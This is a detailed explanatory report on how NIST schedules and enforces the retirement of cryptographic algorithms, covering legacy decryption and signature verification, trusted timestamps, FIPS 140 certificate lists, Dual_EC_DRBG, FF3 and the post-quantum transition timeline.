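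The final report also weakens the case for moving to 128-bit security as an interim step. Under the 2024 draft, RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more would stay acceptable after 2030, with an asterisk warning that the post-quantum transition would affect them. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at all approved key sizes after 2030. An agency that switches to longer RSA keys will still gain strength against ordinary computers, but from 2031 those keys will have the same status as the shorter ones they replaced.

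The discoveries that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 are a good reason to move directly to the post-quantum standards, which, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. But the discoveries also make waiting riskier than it seemed in 2024 for anyone who depends on the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin report that, according to US agencies, the discoveries affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, although they pose no immediate and widespread threat.

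### What a published date achieves, and what it costs

Encryption and signatures work only if both sides support the same algorithm. An agency can't drop an old one while its partners still need it, and a software maker has little reason to add a new one before customers ask. A common date helps break this deadlock, because each party can expect the others to be ready at about the same time. It also helps with purchasing. In 2019, an agency choosing equipment meant to last ten years could rule out anything that depended on TDEA encryption.

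The same date can mislead people about the risk. A 1,024-bit RSA key was no easier to break on 1 January 2014 than on the day before, and readers may take "acceptable through 2030" as an assurance that the algorithm is safe until then. NIST can't give that assurance, because the date comes from a forecast. NIST partly corrects the impression when it deprecates an algorithm before banning it, which warns users that the risk already exists. But the 2024 draft has no deprecation period for some of its changes. For example, generating message authentication codes with 112-bit keys would go straight from acceptable to disallowed at the end of 2030.

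Setting a downgrade date too late exposes data, while setting it too early makes agencies spend money replacing something that would have remained sound, money that may have to come from more urgent security work. The public evidence suggests that NIST was early for 1,024-bit RSA. That is the better error to make with secrets, since nobody can make stolen data secret again.

NIST gives less notice than past transitions have taken, which according to Pogorelec NIST puts at 10 to 20 years. It gave eight years for 1,024-bit RSA signatures and six to seven for TDEA. Deadlines set this way are likely to arrive before everyone is ready, and some have moved.

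| What NIST was retiring | Earlier end date | Later end date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with 1,024-bit RSA keys | 2010 | 2013 | 3 years later |
| Key agreement that doesn't follow NIST's recommendations | 2017 | 2020 | 3 years later |
| Sending keys by RSA with PKCS #1 v1.5 padding | 2017 | 2023 | 6 years later |
| Encrypting with three-key TDEA | 2030, implied by its 112-bit strength | 2023 | 7 years earlier |

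The two rows with an original date of 2017 cover older methods for two computers to agree on a key or for one to send a key to the other. PKCS #1 v1.5 padding fills out a short key to the length RSA needs before encrypting it. In November 2015 Roginsky and Vassilev still described the 2017 end date as part of the plan. Under that schedule the methods became disallowed in January 2018. But in March 2019 Barker and Roginsky rated the non-compliant RSA methods as deprecated, with new end dates. Unless other NIST guidance covered the gap, agencies could then use RSA methods that had been disallowed for over a year.

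Barker and Roginsky explained the delay for RSA signatures, but not this one. In their list of changes, they write only that the revision "provided a termination date" for the key-agreement methods, without mentioning the earlier date. Testing may have contributed to the delay. Roginsky and Vassilev mention that in 2015 laboratories could test products only against the original version of NIST's key-agreement recommendation. For the revised version, makers had to vouch for their own products.

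Every time NIST delays a deadline, it favours the agencies that waited. An agency that replaced its 1,024-bit signing keys by the end of 2010 paid for the work early, while one that did nothing got three more years. If this happens often enough, experienced managers will start to expect published dates to move. NIST can't promise never to move a date, because it would also lose credibility by enforcing one after its own evidence had changed. It can explain why a date has moved, as it did in 2011. Agencies could then tell whether the threat had receded or the replacements weren't ready. Waiting would be safer only if the threat had receded.

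## Legacy use: reading old data and verifying old signatures

After 2013, agencies could no longer sign with 1,024-bit RSA keys, but their files still held years of documents signed that way, along with data encrypted with SKIPJACK and two-key TDEA. If NIST had extended its bans to decryption and verification, agencies would have had to break the rules to read that data or check those signatures. In the 2015 revision, Barker and Roginsky explain that a large quantity of data had only 80-bit protection and that people might still need to process it, at some risk.

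An agency can avoid part of the problem by decrypting its old files and encrypting them again with AES. Signatures are harder to replace because only the signer can sign a document again, and by then the signer may have died, gone out of business or come to regret the deal. Archives must sometimes keep signed data for 30 years or more (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*). A 30-year contract signed in December 2026 with a 2,048-bit RSA key runs until 2056, two decades after NIST plans to disallow RSA at every key length.

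### Decryption: the secret may already be out

Suppose an agency encrypted a file with two-key TDEA in 2010 and sent it over the internet. An adversary who recorded the ciphertext can keep trying to decrypt it for years, whether or not an official opens the file in 2026. A ban on legacy decryption would only shut out the people who are entitled to read the file. Barker and Roginsky conclude in the 2024 draft that such restrictions are not an effective way to manage the risk.

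They recommend telling the user that the data may no longer be secret, and revoking or replacing any secrets in it. The agency can change a database password in minutes, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis or an informant's name. For information like that, the warning only gives the agency time to prepare for the exposure.

The likelihood of exposure depends on where the ciphertext has been, and an appendix to the 2015 revision is more helpful on this than the draft. If an adversary could have recorded the ciphertext, Barker and Roginsky advise the owner to treat the information as unencrypted. If the ciphertext has never left secure storage, the information may still be confidential. Before sending it anywhere, the agency must re-encrypt the data with a stronger algorithm or add a second layer of encryption around the old one.

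Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to.

### Verification: the danger of acting on a forgery

Refusing to accept a weak signature does help, because a forged signature does no harm until somebody relies on it. In the 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky say the main risk is that a weak signature will be used to authorize something, such as a payment. An application can remove this risk by treating the signature as invalid even when the check succeeds. They add that in most cases the application should at least warn users before they trust the signature.

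A warning about an old signature is useful only if someone reads it. An archivist who sees one can look for other records of the same transaction. A server that automatically installs any correctly signed software update has no one to read a warning, so it should reject the old signature. Some devices may be unable to reject it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A device with an old verification algorithm fixed in its hardware would have this problem.

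Rejecting every old signature would also cause harm, because most of them are presumably genuine. A digital signature is supposed to stop the signer from later denying that they signed. Once the key is weak, a party who wants to escape a real contract can claim that somebody forged their signature, and the signature alone can't settle the dispute.

### A contract from 2012, checked in 2026

Suppose that on 5 March 2012 an agency used a 1,024-bit RSA key to sign a contract to pay a supplier $400,000. At the time, NIST rated such keys as deprecated for signing. In 2026 the two sides disagree about the price, and an auditor checks the signature.

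The agency's public key consists of two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Its private key is a third number, d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign, the agency raises the contract's hash value to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder. To verify, the auditor raises the signature to the power e, divides by n and compares the remainder with the hash value. (Real systems first pad the hash value to a standard format.)

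To illustrate the attack with small numbers, let n = 3,233, e = 17 and d = 2,753, and let the genuine contract have the hash value 2,790. Its signature is then 65, and the check succeeds because 65<sup>17</sup> leaves a remainder of 2,790 when divided by n.

A forger who has only the public key factors 3,233 into 53 × 61. The forger then multiplies 52 by 60 to get 3,120 and can quickly work out that d is 2,753, since 17 × 2,753 = 46,801, which is one more than 15 × 3,120. The forger changes the price to $900,000 and leaves the date as 5 March 2012. If the altered contract has the hash value 1,773, its signature is 100. The auditor finds that 100<sup>17</sup> leaves a remainder of 1,773, so this check succeeds too.

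Neither calculation uses the time of signing. The date is part of the text, so the forger can write any date there. Some file formats also store a signing time, but the signer's own software fills it in. The agency could not have prevented the forgery by destroying its private key in 2013, because the forger computes that key from the public one.

With a real 1,024-bit key, factoring is the only hard step. Judging by public factoring records, most forgers may still be unable to do it in 2026, but the auditor can't be sure. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the AI companies' findings and advised people to assume that the findings concern anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

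### Independent records of when a signature existed

The auditor could tell the two contracts apart if there were good evidence that one of the signatures already existed in 2012. In the 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky allow that a user may be able to trust a legacy signature if other records, such as local log files, support its authenticity. The remaining risk depends on how well the agency has protected those logs.

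A useful log identifies the exact file, for example by its hash, because an entry such as "contract received, signature valid" would fit the forged version just as well. The log also needs protection that still works if the signature can be forged. If the agency secured it only with another 1,024-bit RSA key, the forger could rewrite both the log and the contract. A copy stored on a write-once disk or held by an outside auditor would be much harder to change.

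The draft's wording of this exception is slightly wrong. It calls for assurance that nobody altered the signature *before* verification moved to legacy use, although the main danger is a forgery made afterwards. The auditor needs proof that the signature existed before that move and has not changed since.

The date of the change is also only a rough guide to whether an old signature can be trusted. That depends on whether the signature existed before anyone could forge it, and nobody can say exactly when forgery becomes possible. By NIST's 2011 tables, the 2012 contract came too late for the exception, because verification with 1,024-bit keys was already legacy use. Under the draft's pairing rule, the contract would qualify. Its signature is equally hard to forge under either rule.

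### Trusted timestamps

An agency's own log may not convince the other side in a dispute, since the agency could have edited it. A time-stamping authority, an outside service that certifies when data existed, gives stronger evidence. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001) specifies how such a service works.

1. Soon after signing, within minutes or hours, the agency's software computes a hash value of the signature. It sends this value to the authority, together with the name of the hash function and, preferably, a large random number.
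2. The authority adds the time from a trustworthy clock and a unique serial number. It signs all of this with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns the result, called a token.
3. The software checks that the token contains the right hash value, that the authority's signature is valid, and that the random number matches, which shows that the token isn't a replay of an old reply. It then stores the token with the contract.

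The authority receives only a hash value, which reveals nothing useful about the contract. Yet the token protects the contract's text as well as the signature. For a given RSA public key, a signature matches only one hash value, so to reuse the stamped signature, a forger would need a different contract with the same hash value as the original.

In 2026 the auditor first checks the token and confirms that it belongs to this signature. The auditor then reads the time in the token and checks that the agency's certificate was valid and unrevoked at that time. If the signature also passes, the auditor knows that it existed in March 2012, when no publicly known method could have forged it in a realistic time. The forger can still produce the $900,000 contract, but an honest authority will stamp it with a date in 2026.

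A timestamp token shows only the latest date on which the contract could have been signed. The agency might have signed it weeks before requesting the timestamp. The token also doesn't show that the terms were fair or that the person who signed had permission to do so.

The auditor also has to trust the authority. A thief who steals its private key can issue tokens with any date, so Adams and colleagues warn that no token signed with a stolen key can be trusted any more. To guard against this, they suggest keeping an audit trail of every token the authority has issued, or getting a second token from a different authority. If an authority retires a key that nobody has stolen and records the reason properly, its earlier tokens stay valid.

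An agency that didn't get a timestamp token in 2012 can still benefit from getting one now. Suppose someone first factors a 1,024-bit key in 2029. A token from December 2026 would prove that the signature was made before the break, although it wouldn't show that the signature existed before the change of status, as the draft requires. The token would be worthless if someone had secretly broken the key in 2024, and the agency can't rule that out. But a timestamp costs so little that it is still worth getting.

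### Renewing timestamps before they weaken

A token is also a signed document, so it can become easy to forge for the same reasons as the contract. Gondrom and colleagues describe how an archive can renew its tokens before that happens, by obtaining new ones that cover the old ones. The table gives an invented history for the 2012 contract, in which the archive hashes everything with SHA-256 until 2040.

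| Year | What happens | What the archive does |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The agency signs the contract with a 1,024-bit RSA key | Obtains token A, signed with the authority's 2,048-bit RSA key |
| 2021 | The authority's certificate for token A is about to expire | Obtains token B, which covers token A |
| 2026 | Experts begin to doubt RSA at every length | Obtains token C, which covers token B and has a post-quantum signature |
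| 2040 | Researchers find the first serious weaknesses in SHA-256 | Hashes the contract and all three tokens with a new function and obtains token D |

Someone who checks the contract in 2045 has to check every token in the chain. Token D must be valid in 2045, and each earlier token must have been valid when the authority issued the next one. The contract's own signature only has to have been sound in 2012. By 2045 anyone might be able to forge token A, but a forgery made then wouldn't match the hash value that token B covers.

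The 2040 renewal takes much more work than the earlier ones. In 2021 and 2026, the archive only had to hash the previous token, without opening the contract. But a token identifies a document only by its hash value. If SHA-256 fails, a forger may be able to find a second document with the same value, and a new stamp on the old token would match both documents. The archive therefore has to read every document again and hash it with the new function while it can still trust the old hash values.

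Archives use a hash tree to reduce the number of timestamps they need. The software hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. The authority stamps only that value. A tree for 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) documents has 20 levels above the documents. To prove that a document belongs to the tree, the archive needs 20 neighbouring hash values, one from each level below the top, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256. It can delete any document without affecting the proofs for the others.

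An archive has to add a new token before a forger can break 2,048-bit RSA. After that, the forger could make a false token dated 2012 and have an honest authority cover it with a new one. Gondrom and colleagues expect archives to watch closely for news of weakening algorithms, and they name NIST's key-management guide as one source. They also let an archive store algorithms' past and present end dates with the evidence. In their example, 1,024-bit RSA is valid until 2008, five years before NIST's final date for signing. By their date, the 2012 contract's signature was already outdated when the agency signed it, so an auditor has to know whose dates apply.

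T-Systems' *Renewal of timestamps (resigning)*, part of the documentation for an archiving product, advises renewing timestamps regularly, for example every two years, instead of waiting for an announcement. That makes sense because announcements can come late. In the December 2026 disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so others may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet.

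Gondrom and colleagues warned in 2007 that an algorithm may turn out to have been insecure before the public knew. Because many authorities use the same signature algorithm, tokens from all of them would then lose their value together. They recommend keeping at least two parallel sets of evidence, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature algorithms. After the 2026 disclosures, pairing RSA with elliptic curves looks like weak protection, since the same discoveries may affect both. Two post-quantum methods that use different mathematics would be a better pair. NIST's standards include one signature algorithm based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another based only on hash functions.

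Timestamps can conflict with the advice to re-encrypt old data. If an archive timestamped a file in encrypted form, the timestamp covers that exact ciphertext and won't match the file after re-encryption. Adding a second layer of encryption over the first avoids this, because the archive can remove the outer layer and check the timestamp against the original ciphertext.

An archive can keep an old signature convincing for decades after its algorithm fails if it renews the signature's protection in time, but it can't keep encrypted data secret in the same way.

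### Key lengths that don't qualify

Legacy use has a minimum key length. In the 2019 revision, Barker and Roginsky list the shortest key that NIST ever approved for each signature algorithm, and they require agencies to regard verification with any shorter key as an unacceptable risk. The minimum is 1,024 bits for RSA and 160 bits for ECDSA, the main elliptic-curve signature algorithm. Under the 2024 draft, the length of an old RSA key must also be a multiple of 256 bits, which rules out a 1,100-bit key, for example.

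No agency following NIST's earlier rules would have signed with a 768-bit RSA key, so an old federal document with such a signature is suspicious for that reason alone.

But the limit depends on which keys NIST once approved, not on how strong they are. NIST once approved 512-bit keys for DSA, an older signature algorithm, so the 2019 revision permits agencies to verify signatures made with them. The draft retains legacy use for DSA parameters that NIST previously approved. Breaking a 512-bit DSA key takes far less work than factoring a 768-bit RSA number, so a successful check is almost no evidence that the signature is genuine.

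### How NIST's advice has changed since 2015

The 2015 appendix and the 2024 draft deal with the same risks but give different advice.

| Subject | 2015 appendix | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Old encrypted data | Consider whether an adversary could have copied the ciphertext, and re-encrypt before sending it | By default, assume no more secrecy than for unprotected data, tell the user and replace exposed secrets |
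| Old message authentication codes | Keep both the data and the code in secure storage | No separate explanation |
| Old signatures | Remember that the signature might be a forgery | Treat the signature as invalid or show a warning, unless independent records support it |
| User interfaces | No advice | Clearly distinguish legacy data from data with acceptable protection |

The appendix is for readers who will think about each case, while the draft has defaults that programmers can build into software. These defaults protect users who have never heard of legacy use, but NIST gave up some useful detail in exchange. The defaults treat a file that has spent 15 years in a vault the same as one that crossed the internet, although the risks are very different.

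The missing advice on message authentication codes also matters, because the same secret key both creates and verifies these codes. An adversary who recovers an old key can produce a valid code for any message. In 2015, Barker and Roginsky therefore advised keeping both the message and its code where nobody could replace them. The draft's general default still covers this case, but the draft explains the risks only for encryption and signatures.

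The 2019 revision, which has no such appendix, gave agencies very little guidance. Its footnote about captured ciphertext still refers to "Appendix A", which is now a list of references. Neither the 2015 advice on old signatures nor the draft's advice mentions trusted timestamps, although a timestamp from an outside authority is usually better evidence than a log file the agency kept itself.

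## How a status takes effect: product testing and certificate lists

SP 800-131A takes effect through product testing rather than through NIST inspections of agencies. An official buying a firewall can't easily tell whether it still signs with a disallowed key length, so agencies must protect sensitive data with products that have passed testing under FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic products. When NIST lowers an algorithm's status, it can refuse to certify new products that use the algorithm and limit what agencies may do with products it has already certified.

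### Testing under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 covers the cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that does the cryptography. A module can be a complete product, such as a smart card, or a library inside a larger program. The maker hires an accredited laboratory, which tests whether the module computes each algorithm correctly and meets the standard's other requirements at one of four security levels. The laboratory reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the CMVP's reviewers accept the report, they issue a certificate for that version of the module.

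According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected. AES may be acceptable, but an agency's data still counts as unprotected if no laboratory has tested the program that encrypted it, even if that program implements AES correctly.

Testing also delays the arrival of new algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added post-quantum algorithms in April 2025. Its certificate covering them followed in November 2026, about 19 months later, as Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*

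### The active, historical and revoked lists

The CMVP keeps every certificate on one of three lists. The table draws on NIST's *Validated Modules* and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025).

| List | Why a certificate is there | What an agency may do with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The module passed within the last five years, or two years for an interim validation | Use it in new and existing systems |
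| Historical | Its time ran out, it uses an algorithm that is no longer approved, or it depends on another module that became historical | Keep it in existing systems after assessing the risk, but leave it out of new ones |
| Revoked | Usually a security flaw, false information or serious errors in the documentation | Stop using it |

NIST is less clear about buying more copies of a historical module. *Validated Modules* allows agencies to buy them for legacy systems, but NIST's standard notice on historical certificates advises against including these modules in new procurements. An agency that needs ten more of a radio it already uses could reasonably read these texts as allowing the purchase or as advising against it.

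When someone reports a flaw, the CMVP can revoke the certificate, add a caveat or do nothing. If the maker reports the flaw and proposes a date for fixing it, the CMVP may keep the certificate active until it has validated the fix. This gives makers a reason to report flaws, but an agency could meanwhile buy a module with a known flaw from the active list.

SP 800-131A rates an algorithm wherever anyone uses it, whereas the certificate lists grade the result of a past test on one version of one product. AES can remain acceptable while an AES module becomes historical because its test is more than five years old. The laboratory's findings haven't changed, but what an agency may do based on them has. Most AI safety evidence also comes from testing one version of a system under particular conditions, so a status showing what people may currently use that evidence to support would be closer to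 the lists' grades than to the algorithm ratings.

A certificate can also state the limits of the test. For example, NIST certified a module for the Go programming language in November 2026, and the certificate expires on 12 November 2031. It applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

An expiry date five years away can't reflect what researchers discover in the meantime. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University describes certification documents as a snapshot of the product in the past. In her team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after certification. Most of the team's data comes from another scheme,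 Common Criteria, so the share for FIPS 140 may differ. Shorter certificate lifetimes would do little about the other four in ten, which were apparently public by the time of certification.

### How the 2011 draft connected statuses to certificates

In February 2011, a month after the first SP 800-131A, Barker, Roginsky and two colleagues published a draft companion, SP 800-131B, which explained what each algorithm status would mean for products. NIST retired the draft in April 2012 and moved its guidance into the instructions for FIPS 140-2 testing.

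| Algorithm's status | New products | Products already validated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Accept, until the end date if there is one | Remain valid |
| Deprecated | Generally accept until the deprecation period ends | Remain valid until then |
| Restricted | Accept until the end of 2015, if the documentation states the 2<sup>20</sup>-block limit | Review when the period ends |
| Legacy use | Accept for decryption or verification | Remain valid |
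| Disallowed | Refuse | Review, and remove the algorithm from the certificate's approved list if its whole validation falls |

Under these rules, deprecation had little effect on testing. A maker could usually get a new product with a deprecated algorithm certified until the last day of the deprecation period, though the product's documentation had to refer users to NIST's transition tables. The main exception was older random number generators. The CMVP would stop accepting new products that used them before the deprecation period ended.

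If a maker revalidated a module after changing its security-relevant parts, even less than 30 per cent of them, the module had to meet the rules for new products. Lighter revalidations, such as adding another operating system to the certificate, left it in the "already validated" group. Makers therefore had a reason not to improve old code, since doing so could subject the module to the stricter rules for new products.

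The draft was weakest where NIST disallowed only part of what a laboratory had tested. For example, a module might have been able to sign with both 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit RSA keys when signing with the shorter keys became disallowed in 2014. Under the draft, NIST would mark the shorter length as disallowed in the separate record of the algorithm test but leave the module's certificate unchanged. Users had to work out for themselves whether the key lengths in their systems were still allowed.

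### From a disallowed generator to 1,332 certificates

Cryptographic modules use random number generators to make keys, and an attacker who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. X9.31 was one of the older generators that became disallowed at the end of 2015.

According to 2013 slides from Leidos, the CMVP at first planned only to move the X9.31 generator to the non-approved line of each certificate. A module would keep its certificate if at least one approved algorithm remained.

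By 2015 the plan was stricter. NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* describe how the CMVP sorted modules by the generators they contained. Any module with an old generator would go to a "legacy" list, the forerunner of the historical list, even if it also had a new generator. A weak generator affects every algorithm that relies on it, so editing one line of the certificate would have hidden the extent of the problem.

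The CMVP began moving certificates to its historical list in January 2016. Corsec's *CMVP Has Begun Archiving!* reports that 1,332 were moved in the first phase. Corsec sells help with certification and so stood to gain from a large number, but anyone could check the count against the public list. *The CMVP Historical Validation List Is Here with a Vengeance* (Potter, 2017) reports that the historical list had 1,914 modules by March 2017, about two thirds of all those ever validated. That figure also includes modules that had reached the new five-year limit.

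The downgrade spread to products that contained the modules. NIST (2016) announced that from 12 February it would apply the label "legacy" to the affected software on federal employees' identity cards. If the underlying module wasn't back on the main list by 30 June, NIST would remove the card software from the list of approved card software on 1 July.

Some makers could get a certificate back by correcting only the documents. OpenSSL had three certificates for the same module and submitted similar paperwork for all three, without changing the software. According to a message on its mailing list, *FIPS 140-2 X9.31 RNG transition ... still in transition*, the CMVP approved two of the updates while the third was still pending. So a certificate's place on the lists depended partly on how quickly reviewers processed the paperwork.

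### When the algorithm's status and the certificate disagree

A certificate can stay active after an algorithm it lists is downgraded. Encryption with three-key TDEA became disallowed after 2023, and FIPS 140-3 certificates that included it were due to become historical on 1 January 2024, but NIST's transition table exempts FIPS 140-2 certificates. In 2025 an agency could therefore own a module whose active certificate listed a cipher the agency was no longer allowed to use for encryption. An official had to check both the certificate and SP 800-131A.

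The CMVP can also delay a downgrade. An October 2017 notice in NIST's *Archived Notices* explains why the CMVP postponed the 2017 deadline for older key-agreement methods. Widely used protocols relied on methods that NIST's standards left out, so the CMVP would not enforce the deadline until NIST had revised those standards. Until then, manufacturers could still get certification for products that used the old methods.

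Enforcement for one family of these methods came on 1 July 2022, when many modules became historical. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, told cloud providers how to respond in *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022). If the maker had already submitted a replacement for testing, the provider only had to record that it was waiting for the maker. If the replacement was still in development, the provider had to check whether the old module had a known exploit. If it did, the provider had to record an open risk and consider switching to another module; otherwise, the provider needed an official to approve its replacement plan. If no replacement was coming, the provider had to plan a switch to another module.

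FedRAMP's response depended on whether there was a known attack and how soon a replacement would arrive. The list's "historical" label doesn't include either fact, so every organisation that relies on the list has to find out both for itself.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

A much larger group of certificates reached its end date on 21 September 2026. FIPS 140-3 had replaced FIPS 140-2 as the testing standard, and the CMVP had scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to become historical. Ivezic (2026) reported the move the same day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*. NIST doesn't appear to have published how many certificates it moved.

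The move happened because the standard had changed, not because of a new flaw. A module certified in September 2023 therefore lost its active status after three years instead of five. Agencies may keep such modules in existing systems, and NIST advised them to do so until FIPS 140-3 replacements become available. Agencies should no longer put these modules into new systems.

Many replacement modules had not yet been certified. FedRAMP (2026) counted 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications in July 2026, with another 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. A cloud provider whose replacement was still in review or testing could keep the historical module or install the new one before it was certified. FedRAMP wanted the provider to track either choice as an open vulnerability, so an old module that had passed an outdated test got the same label as a new one that hadn't finished the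 current test, though they carry different risks.

NIST had left each agency to judge the risk of using a historical module, but voting systems faced a stricter rule. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) requires them to use modules with a "current" FIPS 140 validation, and in 2026 it ruled that only active certificates count as current, which means a module either meets the requirement or fails it. This ruling alone could have delayed the certification of new voting systems, so the EAC issued separate temporary guidance, *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026).

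### Older TLS versions and the demand for a justification

In November 2026, NIST announced plans to revise its guidelines for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Under the current guidelines, servers "should" support version 1.2. The revision will change that "should" to "may" and will not generally allow versions 1.0 and 1.1.

The plan also affects product testing. After a date the CMVP has yet to set, a module will need a "strong justification" to include TLS 1.2. Including TLS 1.0 or 1.1 in non-governmental servers will require an "exceptional justification". NIST didn't define either term in the announcement or explain who would judge the justifications.

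The requirement resembles deprecation, because people may still use the old version if they have a good enough reason. But the data owner decides whether to use a deprecated algorithm, weighing the risk to its own data. Under the TLS plan, the maker will presumably have to justify the old version to the CMVP before any customer can buy the certified module. A hospital might have ten-year-old infusion pumps that can't use TLS 1.3, which could be a strong reason to include version 1.2, but a bank that buys the same module could then be exposed to the older version's risks without needing it.

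As announced, the demand for a justification is a condition for certification, not a status. A status shows users what they may do now, and NIST can lower it for everyone when the evidence changes. A justification might be examined once and then forgotten for the five years that the certificate stays active. It would work as a status if the certificate showed that the old version was allowed by exception, gave the reason and set a date to end or review the exception. NIST (2005) did part of this when it withdrew the DES cipher and marked each affected module's DES entry "transitional phase only – valid until May 19, 2007".

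## When events overtake the schedule

When an algorithm has failed before its scheduled date, NIST has tended to warn users in a separate notice and change the algorithm's rating in SP 800-131A later, sometimes years later. An official who checked only the tables in SP 800-131A would have kept using the algorithm in the meantime. This happened with a random number generator that may have had a back door and with a method of encrypting card numbers. In December 2026 it began to happen with most of the public-key cryptography in use.

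### Dual_EC_DRBG: from acceptable to disallowed

NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four recommended random number generators. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number and repeats two steps.

1. It multiplies P by the secret number. The horizontal coordinate of the resulting point becomes the new secret number, s.
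2. It multiplies Q by s, takes the horizontal coordinate of the result, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.

Suppose whoever supplied the points chose a number d, computed P as d × Q, and kept d. After seeing one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point s × Q, and check the guess against the next output. Multiplying s × Q by d gives s × P, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. They can then predict every later output and any encryption keys that software makes from those outputs.

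Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. Nobody could tell from the points alone whether anyone had kept d. More than three years later, NIST rated the generator acceptable in its first tables. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken a NIST standard, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG.

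| Date | What NIST did | Rating in the tables then in force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Strongly advised users to stop using the generator | Acceptable |
| April 2014 | Left it out of a draft of the revised standard and urged users to switch quickly | Acceptable |
| June 2015 | Published the revised standard without it | Acceptable |
| November 2015 | Revised SP 800-131A | Disallowed |

NIST never classed the generator as deprecated. That makes sense, because a data owner has to examine a deprecated algorithm's risk before accepting it, and this generator's risk depended on whether someone unknown to the owner had kept a secret number. Users also didn't need years to migrate, since the same NIST document contained three other generators.

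The tables still listed the generator as acceptable for 26 months after NIST had told people to stop using it, which is harder to understand. Anyone who followed NIST's announcements knew not to use it, but the tables exist so that people don't have to follow the announcements.

### FF3: a warning in 2017, a proposed ban in 2024

NIST approved the format-preserving modes FF1 and FF3 in March 2016. About a year later, researchers Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay told NIST of an attack on FF3 that works when the set of possible inputs is small. In April 2017, NIST announced that FF3 was no longer suitable as a general-purpose method.

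NIST then tried to repair FF3. A 2019 draft proposed a variant, FF3-1, which shortened one of the inputs that the attack exploited. In 2021 another researcher published an attack on FF3-1, and in February 2025 NIST proposed dropping the method. NIST seems to have first rated FF3 as disallowed in the October 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky, seven and a half years after the warning. That rating is only a proposal unless NIST finalizes the draft.

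As with Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST's rating of FF3 went straight from acceptable to disallowed, and the useful information for users was in a notice outside the tables. FF3 failed within about a year of approval, so a recent approval is weak evidence that an algorithm will last.

### The post-quantum schedule in draft and final form

NIST published the draft of its post-quantum transition report, NIST IR 8547, in November 2024. In it, Moody and colleagues expected to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030 only at 112 bits of strength. A copy of the draft's signature table from NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, lists algorithms with 128 bits or more as disallowed after 2035, with no earlier deprecation. The elliptic curve P-256, which provides 128 bits and is among the most widely used on the internet, would therefore have stayed acceptable through 2035.

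*NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list. In the first reply, Mike Gardiner found it odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable a few months before disallowing it, and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The final report, published on 27 October 2026, deprecates all approved sizes after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. According to EconoTimes, the five years in between are meant for lower-risk systems and older technology.

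Two other comments, both by Mike Ounsworth, look more important after December 2026. Replying to Moody, he noticed that NIST had no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. He also warned that sorting RSA and elliptic-curve keys by bits of strength would be unstable, since a large improvement in factoring would lower the strength of every RSA key at once. Under the draft, a key whose strength dropped from 128 bits to 112 would have moved to a group with an earlier deprecation date. The final report avoids that problem by treating all key sizes alike.

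In the same discussion, John Mattsson of Ericsson worried that a firm end date in 2035 would force companies to put the first available post-quantum software into production, even though many early implementations had severe bugs. He therefore expected most industries to choose hybrids, which combine an older algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both.

That raised the question of whether a ban on elliptic curves would also ban hybrids that contain them. Andrew Regenscheid, who co-wrote the draft, replied that it would not, as long as the combination stays secure when only the approved part is secure. NIST treats a disallowed algorithm in a hybrid like one it has never approved, so the designer has to assume that the algorithm gives no protection. Ivezic reports that the final version confirms that hybrid key exchange has a route through FIPS 140 testing.

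### Earlier dates for sensitive systems

The 2035 date began as a policy target in National Security Memorandum 10, which the White House issued in 2022, before NIST had published any of the main post-quantum standards. By 2026 the government wanted some systems to move sooner.

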